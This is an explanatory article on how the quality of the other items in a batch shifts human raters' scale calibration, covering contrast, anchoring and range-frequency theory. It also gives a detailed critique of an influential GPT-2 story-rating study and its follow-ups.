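# Scale calibration effects in human rating experiments: how exposure to low-quality examples shifts raters' judgements

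## Rating scales, batches and the ways a judgement can shift

When people score texts, voices or performances on a scale, the score they give one item depends partly on the other items they have seen. Suppose a reader scores ten short stories from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Nine are polished, and the tenth is passable, with clear sentences but a thin plot and an ending that comes too soon. The reader gives it a 2. If the other nine stories were instead gibberish, with characters who change names mid-sentence and events that don't follow from one another, the reader may well give the same story a 4 because it has a plot at all.

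The story is the same in both readings, but the reader's idea of what a 2 or a 4 stands for has changed. *Scale calibration* is the way a rater decides which level of quality each point of the scale represents, and exposure to poor examples seems able to shift it. The ten stories form a *batch*, the set of items one rater scores in one task or session. The passable story is the *target item*, whose content stays fixed while researchers change the items around it and compare its scores. Placing the target item among poor ones does not always raise its score. Some studies find no change, and some find that the score falls.

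### The scales

Research on machine-written text relies heavily on five-point Likert-style items. The name comes from a type of attitude questionnaire in which people mark how far they agree with a statement. In text evaluation there is usually no statement, and the rater picks a number from 1 to 5 for a property such as coherence or grammar. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a count by van der Lee and colleagues in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used Likert scales.

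The numbers on such a scale often come with little explanation. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers in which paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged stories, puns and similar texts. Of the 24 papers with a five-point scale, 19 labelled only the two ends, with words like "lowest" and "highest". Workers on those tasks had to decide for themselves what a 2, a 3 and a 4 meant, and the most obvious clues were the other texts in the batch.

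*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces how rating formats have changed at WMT, the annual machine translation competition. The organisers began in 2006 with separate scores for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well). In 2008 they switched to ranking, which took raters less effort and increased agreement between them. In 2017 they replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which the rater gives a single score between 0 and 100, usually with a slider. In the paper's own format, the rater first marks each error as minor or major, then uses the slider to give an overall score with the marked errors in view.

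A slider offers finer steps than five boxes but does not define them. Under the earlier error-marking guidelines, a score of 66 stood for a good translation with small issues, and raters had to "ensure better translations have higher scores than worse ones", which more or less required them to compare each translation with the rest of the batch. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) replaced these guidelines with five described bands. A score of 85 to 100 means the text needs little or no proofreading, and 0 to 20 means it needs retranslating from scratch. These descriptions tie the score to the work a translator would have to do, which does not depend on the rest of the batch.

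Speech researchers mostly report a *mean opinion score*, a measure that comes from telephone engineering. Listeners hear audio samples one by one and rate each from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of those ratings, so ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5 give a score of 4.0. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets standards for the industry, maintains a vocabulary for the measure in *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*. It distinguishes scores for listening quality from scores for conversational quality, and scores from human listeners from computed estimates. Averaging assumes that the step from "fair" to "good" is as large as the step from "good" to "very good". Listeners may not hear the steps as equal, and the spacing can vary with the language of the labels.

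### One at a time, side by side, or a choice between two

In *isolated rating* the rater sees and scores one item at a time. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) used a strict version in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*. Each worker scored 100 translations in sequence and could not return to an earlier score. The screen showed a human translation for comparison and a slider that started at the far left. Isolated rating still has a batch, because although the screen shows one item at a time, a worker on the fiftieth translation remembers many of the previous forty-nine.

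Some researchers let raters revise their scores as they work through a batch. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), which compared creative writing by people and language models, experienced assessors received all the stories at once and could change earlier ratings. This lets raters correct their first few scores after learning how good or bad the stories get, but it also gives the rest of the batch more chances to influence every score.

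In *side-by-side rating*, the rater sees two or more items together and scores each one. In the evaluation in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), the rater read several continuations of the same story prompt, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 5. One continuation was written by a human, and the others were produced by different decoding methods (rules by which a language model picks its next word). The human-written text in such a comparison is called the *reference text*.

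*Pairwise choice* drops the scale, which removes the problem of calibrating it. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers saw a question with two answers and picked the better one or called a tie, after a compulsory 20-second wait meant to make them read. However, a choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good. Results can also still depend on which items are compared. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a system that happens to face only the strongest opponents will lose more often than it deserves, so researchers need a statistical model to recover a fair ranking.

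### How poor items get into a batch

Few researchers set out to make their raters read rubbish. It tends to arrive as a side effect of reasonable decisions.

One such decision is to include weak baselines, which are older or smaller systems that a new one is compared with. An experiment in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) used five story prompts per rater and five continuations of each prompt, one by a human writer and one from each of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, ranging from the small "ada" to the large "davinci". A rater scoring a davinci story in that experiment can compare it with ada stories. In a study that compared davinci only with human writers, the same story would appear alongside stronger ones.

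Researchers also include bad items on purpose. A *control item* is an item of known quality used to check whether the rater is paying attention, and the easiest way to be sure an item is bad is to damage it deliberately. In the study by Haq and colleagues, about a fifth of each 100-translation task consisted of control items. Some were exact repeats, which a consistent worker should score the same way twice. Others were copies of real translations in which the researchers had swapped words at random, and a worker who scores those as highly as the intact versions is probably not reading. Only 42 of the 225 workers in the text-only condition passed the check. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) also used ratings from a mixture of genuine and deliberately degraded translations. Researchers can leave control items out of the final ranking, as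 Haq and colleagues did, but raters have still read them while making their other judgements.

Poor items can also come from experimental models, which sometimes produce nonsense. Karpinska and colleagues, who in 2021 first raised the suspicion for machine-written stories that incoherent text makes raters more generous, used output from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Many of its stories wandered away from the prompt within a few sentences. Researchers cannot just remove such items, because they are what the study is meant to measure.

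### Names for the shifts

*Contrast* is a shift in an item's rating away from the quality of the items around it, so the same item scores higher among poor items and lower among good ones. The passable story that goes from a 2 to a 4 among gibberish is an example.

*Assimilation* is a shift towards the surrounding items, so low-quality items lower the score of a better one. If the passable story contains an odd but deliberate turn of phrase, a reader who has just read nine pages of gibberish may take it for another malfunction, stop looking for the point, and give the story a 1. The batch is the same as in the contrast example, but the score moves the opposite way. Theories of why a rating depends on the other items have to explain when each effect occurs.

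*Anchoring* means adjusting too little from a starting value, such as the score just given. For example, a rater has put one translation at 20 on the slider, and the next deserves a 60. The rater moves up from 20 but stops at 50 because that already feels like a generous jump. In a batch full of poor items, anchoring on the previous score produces the same downward pull as assimilation. Assimilation describes only the direction of a shift, and anchoring is one possible cause. The starting value can also come from outside the batch. A slider that always begins at zero gives every item the same low starting point, so any pull from it should affect the scores of good and bad neighbours alike.

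*Drift* is a gradual change in a rater's strictness as they work. A teacher marking 200 stories might give one a 4 in the morning and an equally good one a 3 by the evening, because they are tired or have read more stories. Early scores are especially likely to be unstable. The English teachers whom Karpinska and colleagues interviewed said they needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate their ratings. Drift can occur even when all the items in a batch are similar in quality. But if the poor items all come late, drift is hard to tell apart from contrast, so careful researchers shuffle the order.

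### Three meanings of "more lenient"

The claim that gibberish makes raters more lenient is ambiguous, and the errors that follow depend on which meaning is correct. The table gives invented average scores for three stories, one strong, one passable and one weak. The first row shows their scores in a batch of good stories, and the other rows show what they might receive when gibberish fills the rest of the batch.

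| | Strong story | Passable story | Weak story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good company | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gibberish: all scores rise | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Gibberish: the gaps shrink | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Gibberish: the order changes | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

If all scores rise by the same half point, the ranking of the stories and the distances between them stay correct, but claims about absolute scores become unreliable. A report that readers rated the passable story above the midpoint of the scale partly reflects the gibberish they also read.

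These shifts also make scores hard to compare across studies. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, report that the text-to-speech system Tacotron 2 had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences and technical set-up all differed, so the decline proves little by itself, but Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the score fell because the competing systems had improved. Listeners show *range-equalizing bias*, a tendency to spread their scores over the whole scale whatever the actual range of quality, so a system can score lower when it is rated alongside better ones. The telecommunication union warns in its guidance against directly comparing mean opinion scores from separate experiments, unless researchers designed the experiments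 for that purpose.

When the gaps between scores shrink, researchers can miss a real improvement. The ranking in the third row of the table is intact, but the passable story's lead over the weak one has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. With the usual scatter in human ratings, a lead that small can easily fail a test of statistical significance. Something like this happened when listeners re-rated three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, alongside four modern ones. Cooper and Yamagishi report that the three older systems kept their order but each lost a full point, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

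A change of order is the worst of the three, since most evaluations are run to produce a ranking. Items with similar scores to begin with are the most likely to change order. In Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests, the systems that swapped places when rated alongside different systems had not differed significantly in the original test.

A uniform rise in scores preserves rankings only if all the items being compared were rated in the same kind of batch. Suppose a passable story gets a 3.5 among gibberish, while a slightly better story, rated by someone else among polished work, gets a 3.2. Each score is reasonable relative to its batch, but the worse story ranks higher. A study runs this risk when some raters see only human-written stories and others see only machine-written ones.

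### Standardised scores and agreement between raters

Researchers have a routine remedy for raters who differ in strictness. They convert each score x into a standardised score, or z-score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean and the standard deviation (the typical distance of scores from the mean) come from all of one rater's scores. If a strict rater gives three translations 30, 40 and 50 and a generous one gives them 60, 70 and 80, both sets become −1, 0 and 1, which removes the difference in strictness. The calculation assumes that the raters saw batches of similar quality, because a low mean can come from a strict rater or a poor batch. This assumption causes problems when researchers try to correct for differences between batches.

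*Inter-rater agreement* is the degree to which different people give the same item the same score. On a 0–100 scale, researchers can measure it by the average distance between two raters' scores. In the small trial by Zouhar and colleagues, that distance fell from 15.9 points to 13.4 after they introduced the described bands along with a clearer tutorial and a stepped, colour-coded scale. For short scales, researchers prefer statistics such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The story assessors in *A Confederacy of Models* reached a kappa of 0.48, which by convention counts as moderate. Raters can agree closely even when their calibration has shifted, because reading the same low-quality texts may have made them all more generous.

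## The story-rating study that proposed the effect

The suspicion that incoherent text makes raters generous comes from a study by Karpinska and colleagues, who wanted to know whether researchers could rely on crowdworkers to score machine-written stories at all. Partway through, they got an unexpected result and offered a shift in scale calibration as the explanation. They gave this explanation one sentence in their paper and ran one further crowd experiment to follow it up.

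### What other researchers were doing

Karpinska and colleagues open the study with a survey of 45 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2020. They left out papers on translation and summarisation, where evaluation methods were better established. A typical paper used about 100 items and three workers per item. Fourteen papers did not give the number of raters, 32 did not describe the workers' qualifications, and 35 did not report their pay.

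The researchers report that most of the surveyed papers had workers score only the model's stories, with no human-written ones for comparison. A score that looks good, such as an average coherence of 3.8 out of 5, means little unless readers know what the same workers would have given a competent human writer.

The survey recorded thirteen things about each paper, including how many systems it tested and whether it included human-written text. It didn't record which items each worker saw together, so although it shows how common isolated rating was, it can't show how often workers had a batch made up entirely of poor text.

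### The experiment

Karpinska and colleagues drew 200 prompts at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of about 300,000 short stories that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. Each prompt came with a human-written story, which served as the reference text. The researchers then trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on other stories from the collection and used it to generate stories from the same prompts. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer, ending on a full sentence, so that raters could not use length to identify the machine-written ones.

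Workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on four attributes:

- grammar, or how correct the text is;
- coherence, or how well the sentences fit together;
- relevance, or how closely the story follows the prompt;
- likability, or how enjoyable it is.

The researchers labelled only the ends of the scale, as in most of the five-point studies they had surveyed. Three workers judged each story, giving 600 scores per attribute for each kind of text. The researchers accepted only workers in English-speaking countries who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. They recruited new workers for every experiment so that nobody would judge the same story twice, and launched each experiment on a weekday at about the same time.

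Three groups of workers rated only human stories, each group on a different day. Another group rated only GPT-2 stories, and a final group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for each prompt on one screen and scored both. Three English teachers also rated all 400 stories, one at a time.

| Average score | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories alone, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
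| Crowd, human stories alone, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd, human stories alone, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

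When rated alone, the GPT-2 stories scored almost as high as the human ones. They scored 0.10 to 0.29 lower on coherence, depending on the day, and matched the human stories on likability on two days out of three. When raters saw the stories side by side, the gap grew to 0.44 on coherence and 0.79 on relevance. Grammar ratings hardly differed in any condition, as one would expect, since GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that didn't form a coherent story.

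According to the paper's summary, workers who see one kind of text at a time cannot reliably tell the two apart. In the appendix results, however, workers did detect a small difference each day, though the attributes varied. The human stories had a statistically significant lead on coherence and relevance on the first day, on relevance and likability on the second, and on coherence on the third.

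Karpinska and colleagues proposed that the gap was so small because raters "repeatedly confronted with incoherent model-generated text" become more generous than raters who read only coherent stories. Showing both stories together should remove that difference in generosity. The gaps were larger when raters saw the stories side by side, which appeared to confirm the explanation.

### How well the explanation fits

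If raters score a story higher when the stories around it are worse, then pairing GPT-2 stories with human stories should lower the GPT-2 scores and raise the human scores, compared with rating each kind separately. The GPT-2 scores did fall, by 0.43 on coherence and 0.74 on relevance, but the human scores didn't rise. The human stories scored 3.83 on coherence, lower than on any of the three days when workers saw only human stories, and their relevance and likability scores stayed within the range of those days. Their coherence score had room to rise, since the teachers gave the same stories 4.38. Simple contrast therefore correctly predicts the fall in the GPT-2 scores but wrongly predicts a rise in the human scores. Range–frequency theory, which also considers how the items are spread over the range, allows for more complicated patterns.

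The workers in the side-by-side condition may just have been stricter. Subtracting the fall in scores for human-written stories from the fall for GPT-2 stories roughly corrects for this. The remaining drop for GPT-2 is 0.15 to 0.34 on coherence and 0.52 to 0.77 on relevance, depending on the day used for comparison. Strictness therefore probably doesn't explain all of the drop in relevance, but the effect on coherence, the attribute in the hypothesis, could be quite small.

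Even a solid effect would not show that the batch was responsible, because the side-by-side condition changed two things at once. It added human stories to the worker's batch, and it put them on the same screen as the GPT-2 stories, where the worker could compare the two directly. A worker who sees a story about fugitive dentists next to one that drops the dentists can rate the second lower for relevance without any change in how they use the scale. The researchers did not include the group needed to separate these explanations, one that read human and GPT-2 stories in the same batch but on separate screens, ideally with the share of GPT-2 stories varying from worker to worker.

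The workers' agreement with one another also fits poorly with the idea that side-by-side rating fixed their calibration. If they had all learned from the pairs what a 2 or a 4 stood for, they should have given the same story more similar scores. Krippendorff's alpha for the coherence of the GPT-2 stories was 0.05 when workers saw them alone and 0.04 side by side, both close to chance. For the human stories it was 0.07 side by side and between −0.03 and 0.14 on the three separate days. The averages moved apart, but individual workers still did not share a scale. More agreement was reasonable to hope for, because *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), an earlier experiment with chatbot output, had found that participants who saw an anchor value rated closer to it and were generally more consistent than those who didn't.

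#### Who supplied the ratings

A rater has to read a fair number of incoherent stories before they change the rater's standards, but most of the workers rated only one or two stories. A worker who judged a single GPT-2 story was not "repeatedly confronted" with such stories, and had to guess what a 3 meant from experience outside the task.

Counting workers is a little misleading, though, because a small fraction of them supplied most of the ratings. These prolific workers read enough stories for their scales to shift, and they strongly influenced the averages, but they were often also the ones rushing. Karpinska and colleagues found that Amazon overstates working times because some workers accept many tasks at once and go through them in separate browser tabs. Amazon reported an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker whose true average was 22 seconds and median 13, for a passage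 of up to 150 words and four judgements. Because the workers who saw the most bad stories were often the least careful readers, the study can't separate the effect of exposure from that of careless reading.

Rushed reading could produce the small gap without any shift in calibration. Someone who skims gives much the same middling score to everything, which pulls good stories down and bad ones up. When the researchers removed raters with a median time under 40 seconds from the second day's data, the average coherence of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, about as much as GPT-2's coherence score fell between the isolated and side-by-side conditions. The same filter would have removed between 20% and 72% of the ratings, depending on the experiment, but the paper reports filtered averages only for that one day, so it's unclear how careful readers alone would have scored the GPT-2 stories.

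Workers spent an average of 135 seconds on each human story on the first day and 92 seconds on each GPT-2 story. The teachers took longer on the GPT-2 stories, averaging 87 seconds compared with 70 for the human ones. An incoherent story takes longer to read if one is trying to follow it, so the workers' faster pace suggests that many were not trying to follow the GPT-2 stories.

Ratings also varied between groups. The three groups who rated identical human stories on different days differed by 0.19 on coherence, 0.25 on relevance and 0.36 on likability. Only one group rated the GPT-2 stories alone, so nobody knows how much its 3.82 for coherence would have changed on another day. The drop of 0.74 on relevance is about three times the spread between days and probably real, but the drop of 0.43 on likability is barely larger than the spread. A different pool of workers could also reverse the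 result. When the researchers restricted the task to people outside the main English-speaking countries, those workers gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, significantly less than the 3.82 the usual pool gave GPT-2.

### The teachers

Each of the three teachers had a degree or certificate in teaching English and rated the same 200 human and 200 GPT-2 stories as the crowd. They rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. Like the crowd in the isolated conditions, they never saw the two kinds together, but they still rated the human stories higher, by 0.65 on coherence, 1.28 on relevance and 0.73 on likability.

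The teachers gave GPT-2 almost the same coherence score as the crowd did, 3.73 against 3.82. They differed more on the human stories, which the teachers scored 0.27 to 0.46 higher. Careless reading by the crowd explains that better than generosity does. (The paper's running text makes the teachers look harsher because it compares their GPT-2 scores with the crowd's first-day scores for human stories.) On relevance, however, the crowd was lenient towards GPT-2, giving it 3.44 where the teachers gave it 2.54.

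The teachers had also read 200 human stories before they read any by GPT-2, whereas the crowdworkers who rated GPT-2 had read none. Contrast with the human stories could have lowered the teachers' scores for GPT-2 and widened the gap. The study should have included a second group of teachers who read the stories in the opposite order, but it did not.

In interviews afterwards, the teachers described something close to the proposed effect. They said they had to recalibrate when they started on the GPT-2 stories because the quality was so much lower, and that having the human stories alongside would have made this easier. Recalibrating presumably meant loosening their standards so that the better GPT-2 stories could still earn a 4. If so, the scores understate the real difference in quality. But the teachers were describing how the work felt, and the study did not measure how far their standards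 moved. The teachers needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most crowdworkers never rated that many.

The three teachers found coherence the hardest attribute to judge in the GPT-2 stories. They didn't know the author was a machine, so they spent time looking for the intention behind its odd turns. All three gave the same coherence score to only 13% of the GPT-2 stories, compared with 25% of the human ones. Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed badly. They reached agreement on about 80% of them, where the disagreement had often arisen because one teacher had missed a reference or misread the prompt. The remaining disagreements arose because one teacher was stricter than the other.

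Karpinska and colleagues repeated the teacher experiment with three certified teachers hired on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The teachers again rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories after a break of a few days. They rated the human stories 4.55 for coherence and the GPT-2 stories 3.99. They also rated the human stories significantly higher on relevance and likability. The result shows that the first three teachers weren't unusual, though both experiments share the limitation of a fixed order.

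### The closest thing to a direct test

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, came nearest to running the missing conditions, mostly by accident. They wanted human scores to compare with those of language models, so they followed the 2021 setup of 200 WritingPrompts prompts and a fine-tuned GPT-2, with three certified teachers from Upwork as raters. But they reversed the order, so the teachers rated the GPT-2 stories first and then the human stories. They allowed no break between the two sets because a long pause might have let the teachers' standards change. After reviewers of the paper asked why the two kinds of story had not been mixed, Chiang and Lee hired three more teachers to rate all 400 stories in random order, one per page.

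The averages below are for coherence, which Chiang and Lee call cohesiveness but define with the same question.

| Teachers' coherence scores | GPT-2 | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpinska and colleagues, human first, GPT-2 a week later | 3.73 | 4.38 | 0.65 |
| Karpinska and colleagues, Upwork, human first, GPT-2 days later | 3.99 | 4.55 | 0.56 |
| Chiang and Lee, GPT-2 first, human straight after | 3.19 | 4.29 | 1.10 |
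| Chiang and Lee, random mix | 3.49 | 4.35 | 0.86 |

The GPT-2 scores in the third row, where the teachers had read only GPT-2 stories, are the lowest in the table. If a run of incoherent stories made raters generous, these would be the highest GPT-2 scores. When the GPT-2 stories were randomly mixed with human stories, they scored 0.30 higher on both coherence and likability (likability rose from 2.59 to 2.89), while their relevance score barely changed (2.38 and 2.37). None of these results support a contrast effect, and the coherence and likability scores suggest the opposite.

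This is still weak evidence, because each row averages the ratings of only three teachers. If one of them is a full point stricter than the others, the group's average falls by a third of a point, which is more than the difference between the separate and mixed conditions. Comparing the gap between human and GPT-2 stories removes most of that problem, because a strict teacher is strict with both. The hypothesis predicts that the gaps on relevance, coherence and likability will all be larger when the stories are mixed. The gap on relevance was larger (1.34 against 0.97 in the separate blocks), but the gaps on coherence (0.86 against 1.10) and likability were smaller. This comparison is also imperfect, because the teachers in the separate condition rated the human stories directly after 200 bad ones, and contrast might have raised those scores too.

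These teachers said they needed five to ten stories to calibrate, about half as many as the teachers in 2021. Each of them rated 400 stories, so they had far more chance than the crowdworkers to develop a stable scale, and the result may not apply to someone who rates only two stories.

### How later studies used the advice

Other researchers adopted the study's recommendations more readily than they tested its explanation. *RankGen* (2022) cites the poor quality of Mechanical Turk ratings as the reason for hiring freelancers, who chose between two texts instead of giving scores. *A Confederacy of Models* argues that its experienced assessors, who could revise earlier ratings, needed separate calibration less.

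Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) used the side-by-side design in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*. They collected crowd ratings for 1,056 stories by ten systems and human writers, and showed the human story next to each one "so that the workers could calibrate their judgment". Human stories averaged 4.43 for coherence and GPT-2 stories 3.29, a gap more than twice as wide as in the 2021 side-by-side condition. But the researchers also hired only workers with Amazon's top qualification, rejected any judgement made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character in the story. They had no condition in which stories were rated in isolation, so it is unclear how much showing the human story contributed to the gap.

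Crowdworkers can tell strong stories from weak ones under some conditions. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers rate WritingPrompts stories by GPT-3, three older systems and human writers. GPT-3 scored 4.67 for coherence, the human stories 4.22 and the older systems between 2.63 and 3.08. The human stories' ratings suffered because Xie and colleagues had cut the stories off after ten sentences, often before a proper ending. Three fifths of the stories in the pool came from the older systems, so contrast may have raised GPT-3's score, but this can't be checked without a second pool that leaves those systems out.

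No replication with human raters and models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, and the original set-up no longer resembles normal practice because current models write coherent stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on eleven dimensions without knowing their source. The ratings differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI. A researcher who wanted incoherent stories today would have to use an old model or damage good stories on purpose. That would be a better experiment than the one in 2021, because the researcher could choose the share of bad stories and keep the target items fixed.

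Much of the recent work on fiction also uses pairwise choice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 such judgements. When the AI worked from prompts alone, 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human prose, while 516 general readers favoured the AI's writing quality. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), trained annotators judged the human narrative more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. The expert and general readers in the first study disagreed much as teachers and crowdworkers did in 2021, but pairwise choice has no rating scale that could shift. Differences in taste and attention can produce this kind of disagreement without a calibration effect.

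The closest recent experiment on batch composition used language models as raters. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models grade 2,000 items in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches and had the models grade them again. On two of the three tasks, spotting harmful comments and marking short student answers, between 11% and 22% of the decisions changed. Most of the change came from the order of the items and each item's position in the prompt, and roughly a tenth to a fifth came from which items shared the batch. Xie and Alanwar also swapped in either neighbouring texts or the model's own earlier verdicts from a different batch, and found that both influenced its decisions. But they assigned items at random, so no batch was poor throughout, and the experiment did not test whether a run of bad items would make the models more generous.

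## Theories of why a rating depends on the other items

Psychologists studied these shifts for decades before crowdworkers began scoring machine-written stories. They mostly used simple materials such as lines, weights and dot patterns, because a researcher can measure a line and be sure that it is the same in every batch. Bless and Schwarz (2010) divide the resulting theories into those in which the other items change the standard the rater compares the target item with, and those in which they change the rater's impression of the target item itself. Theories about the standard are good at predicting when contrast will occur, and they treat it as the normal case, but they largely leave out how the other items could change the rater's impression of the target.

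### Adaptation level

The American psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge each item against an *adaptation level*, the level that seems neutral to them at the moment. After a run of heavy weights, a medium one feels light. The adaptation level is roughly a running average of the items a person has met so far, adjusted somewhat for experience from before the task.

Suppose five stories have true qualities of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each point of quality above or below the average changes a story's rating by half a point. The average is 8, so the story of quality 8 seems neutral and gets a 3 out of 5. If a researcher adds five incoherent stories of quality 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average falls to 5. The story of quality 8 then goes from 3.0 to 4.5 and the story of quality 6 from 2.0 to 3.5, a gain of 1.5 points each. In its simplest form, the theory predicts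 that raters will be more lenient towards everything, at least until scores reach the top of the scale.

Raters respond to the range of a batch and to where most of its items lie, as well as to its average. In the early 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci compared batches that differed in their average, their median and the midpoint between their extremes. The results contradicted Helson's account, in which only the average matters.

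### Range and rank

Parducci's *range–frequency theory* treats a rating as a compromise between two habits. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, describe them as a tendency to divide the range of items into equal parts and a tendency to use every point of the scale equally often. For an item of quality s in a batch of N items, the calculation on a five-point scale is:

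- R = (s − min) / (max − min), the item's position between the worst and the best item in the batch;
- F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1), its position in the queue, where the worst item has rank 1;
- J = wR + (1 − w)F, the compromise, where w is the weight the rater gives to the range;
- rating = 1 + 4J.

In experiments, w is usually near 0.5. With that value, the batch of qualities 6 to 10 gets scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. When the five incoherent stories are added, the story of quality 6 lies six tenths of the way up the new range, so R is 0.6. It is also sixth from the bottom out of ten, so F is 5/9, or about 0.56. J is then 0.58, and the story's rating rises from 1, the lowest score available, to 3.3.

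| Quality of story | Good batch only | Plus one story of quality 0 | Plus stories of quality 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Incoherent stories raise the ratings of some decent stories more than others, so it is inexact to say that they make raters lenient. The weakest decent story gains 2.3 points, the middling one gains 1.2, and the best gains nothing because it already had a 5. The distance between the weakest and the best shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.7. A researcher who compares two decent systems in such a batch still gets the right order but loses more than half of the difference between them. The raters are also not lenient towards the incoherent stories. The story of quality 4 gets a 2.7 in the mixed batch, but would get a 5 in a batch of only gibberish.

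The middle column shows that one terrible story produces about 70% of the whole shift, because it extends the range by itself, while the other four only add more items at the bottom of the ranking. On this theory, a single scrambled text included as a control item could move the other scores more than several additional weak baselines would.

A related result concerns the average score of a whole batch. On the 0-to-1 scale of J, it is

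average J = 0.5 + w × (mean − midpoint) / (max − min)

where the midpoint lies halfway between the worst and best items. The absolute quality of the batch drops out. Evenly spaced gibberish and evenly spaced masterpieces both average 3.0. Adding the single story of quality 0 to the good batch lowers its average quality from 8 to 6.7 and *raises* its average rating from 3.0 to 3.3.

The formula explains why human and GPT-2 stories received similar scores in the 2021 story-rating study when raters saw them in separate batches. But like simple contrast, it wrongly predicts that the human stories' scores would rise when raters saw both kinds together.

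Mellers and Birnbaum tested the part of the theory about rank. They gave students a sheet with eleven squares containing between 12 and 90 dots and asked how dark each one was. Six squares were the same for everybody, and the other five were mostly light on one version of the sheet (14 to 23 dots) and mostly dark on the other (47 to 77 dots). Both versions ran from 12 to 90 dots, so the range stayed the same and only the ranks changed. The square with 27 dots was eighth from the lightest on one sheet and third on the other. With w = 0.5, the formula predicts that this square's ratings on the two sheets will differ by exactly one point on a five-point scale. The ratings curved in the direction the theory predicts, both on a scale from 1 to 5 and on one from 1 to 100.

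Some of the students instead estimated how many times darker each square was than a standard one. Every group judged the 40-dot square to be darker than the 27-dot square. But the group whose sheet had mostly light squares gave the 27-dot square a higher number than the group whose sheet had mostly dark squares gave the 40-dot square. Someone comparing those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the 27-dot square looked darker.

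### Where real raters depart from the formula

The formula gives the best item in a batch a 5 and the worst a 1, however good or bad they are. Real raters give less extreme scores, because they also compare the items with other things they have read. The English teachers in the 2021 study, for example, rated the two kinds of story in separate blocks but still scored the human stories higher. A rater's range can even include items that the rater has only imagined. In a gambling game that Parducci and a colleague ran in the 1970s, players could win up to $200 and lose at most $100. They rated the largest loss as only moderately dissatisfying, apparently because they thought a loss of $200 was also possible. Researchers therefore cannot work out a rater's range from the batch alone.

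Researchers therefore cannot remove context by following some psychologists' recommendation to ask each person for a single rating. Mellers and Birnbaum object that each person then supplies their own comparisons, which the researcher cannot know.

Parducci found that the effect weakens with more rating categories and strengthens with more distinct items. A slider from 0 to 100 does not necessarily prevent it, since Mellers and Birnbaum still found a large effect on a 100-point scale when they used eleven squares. The range half of the formula seems to describe the range-equalizing bias seen in speech tests.

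The formula also leaves out time. It assumes that the rater knows the whole batch, which no rater does at the start. A rater who gives the first story a 5 has no higher score to give if the second one is better. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, describe how raters generally avoid extreme scores early in a series, and gymnastics coaches exploit this by sending out their best performer last. *Non-Stationary Response Distribution*, a study of how people use rating categories during a session, found that average ratings drift upwards, so the rule that turns an item into a number does not stay fixed.

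### The pull of the last score

Rank and range describe the influence of the whole batch. The item just before the target often has a separate influence, which can work in the opposite direction. For example, a rater who anchors on a score of 1 rates the next story too low.

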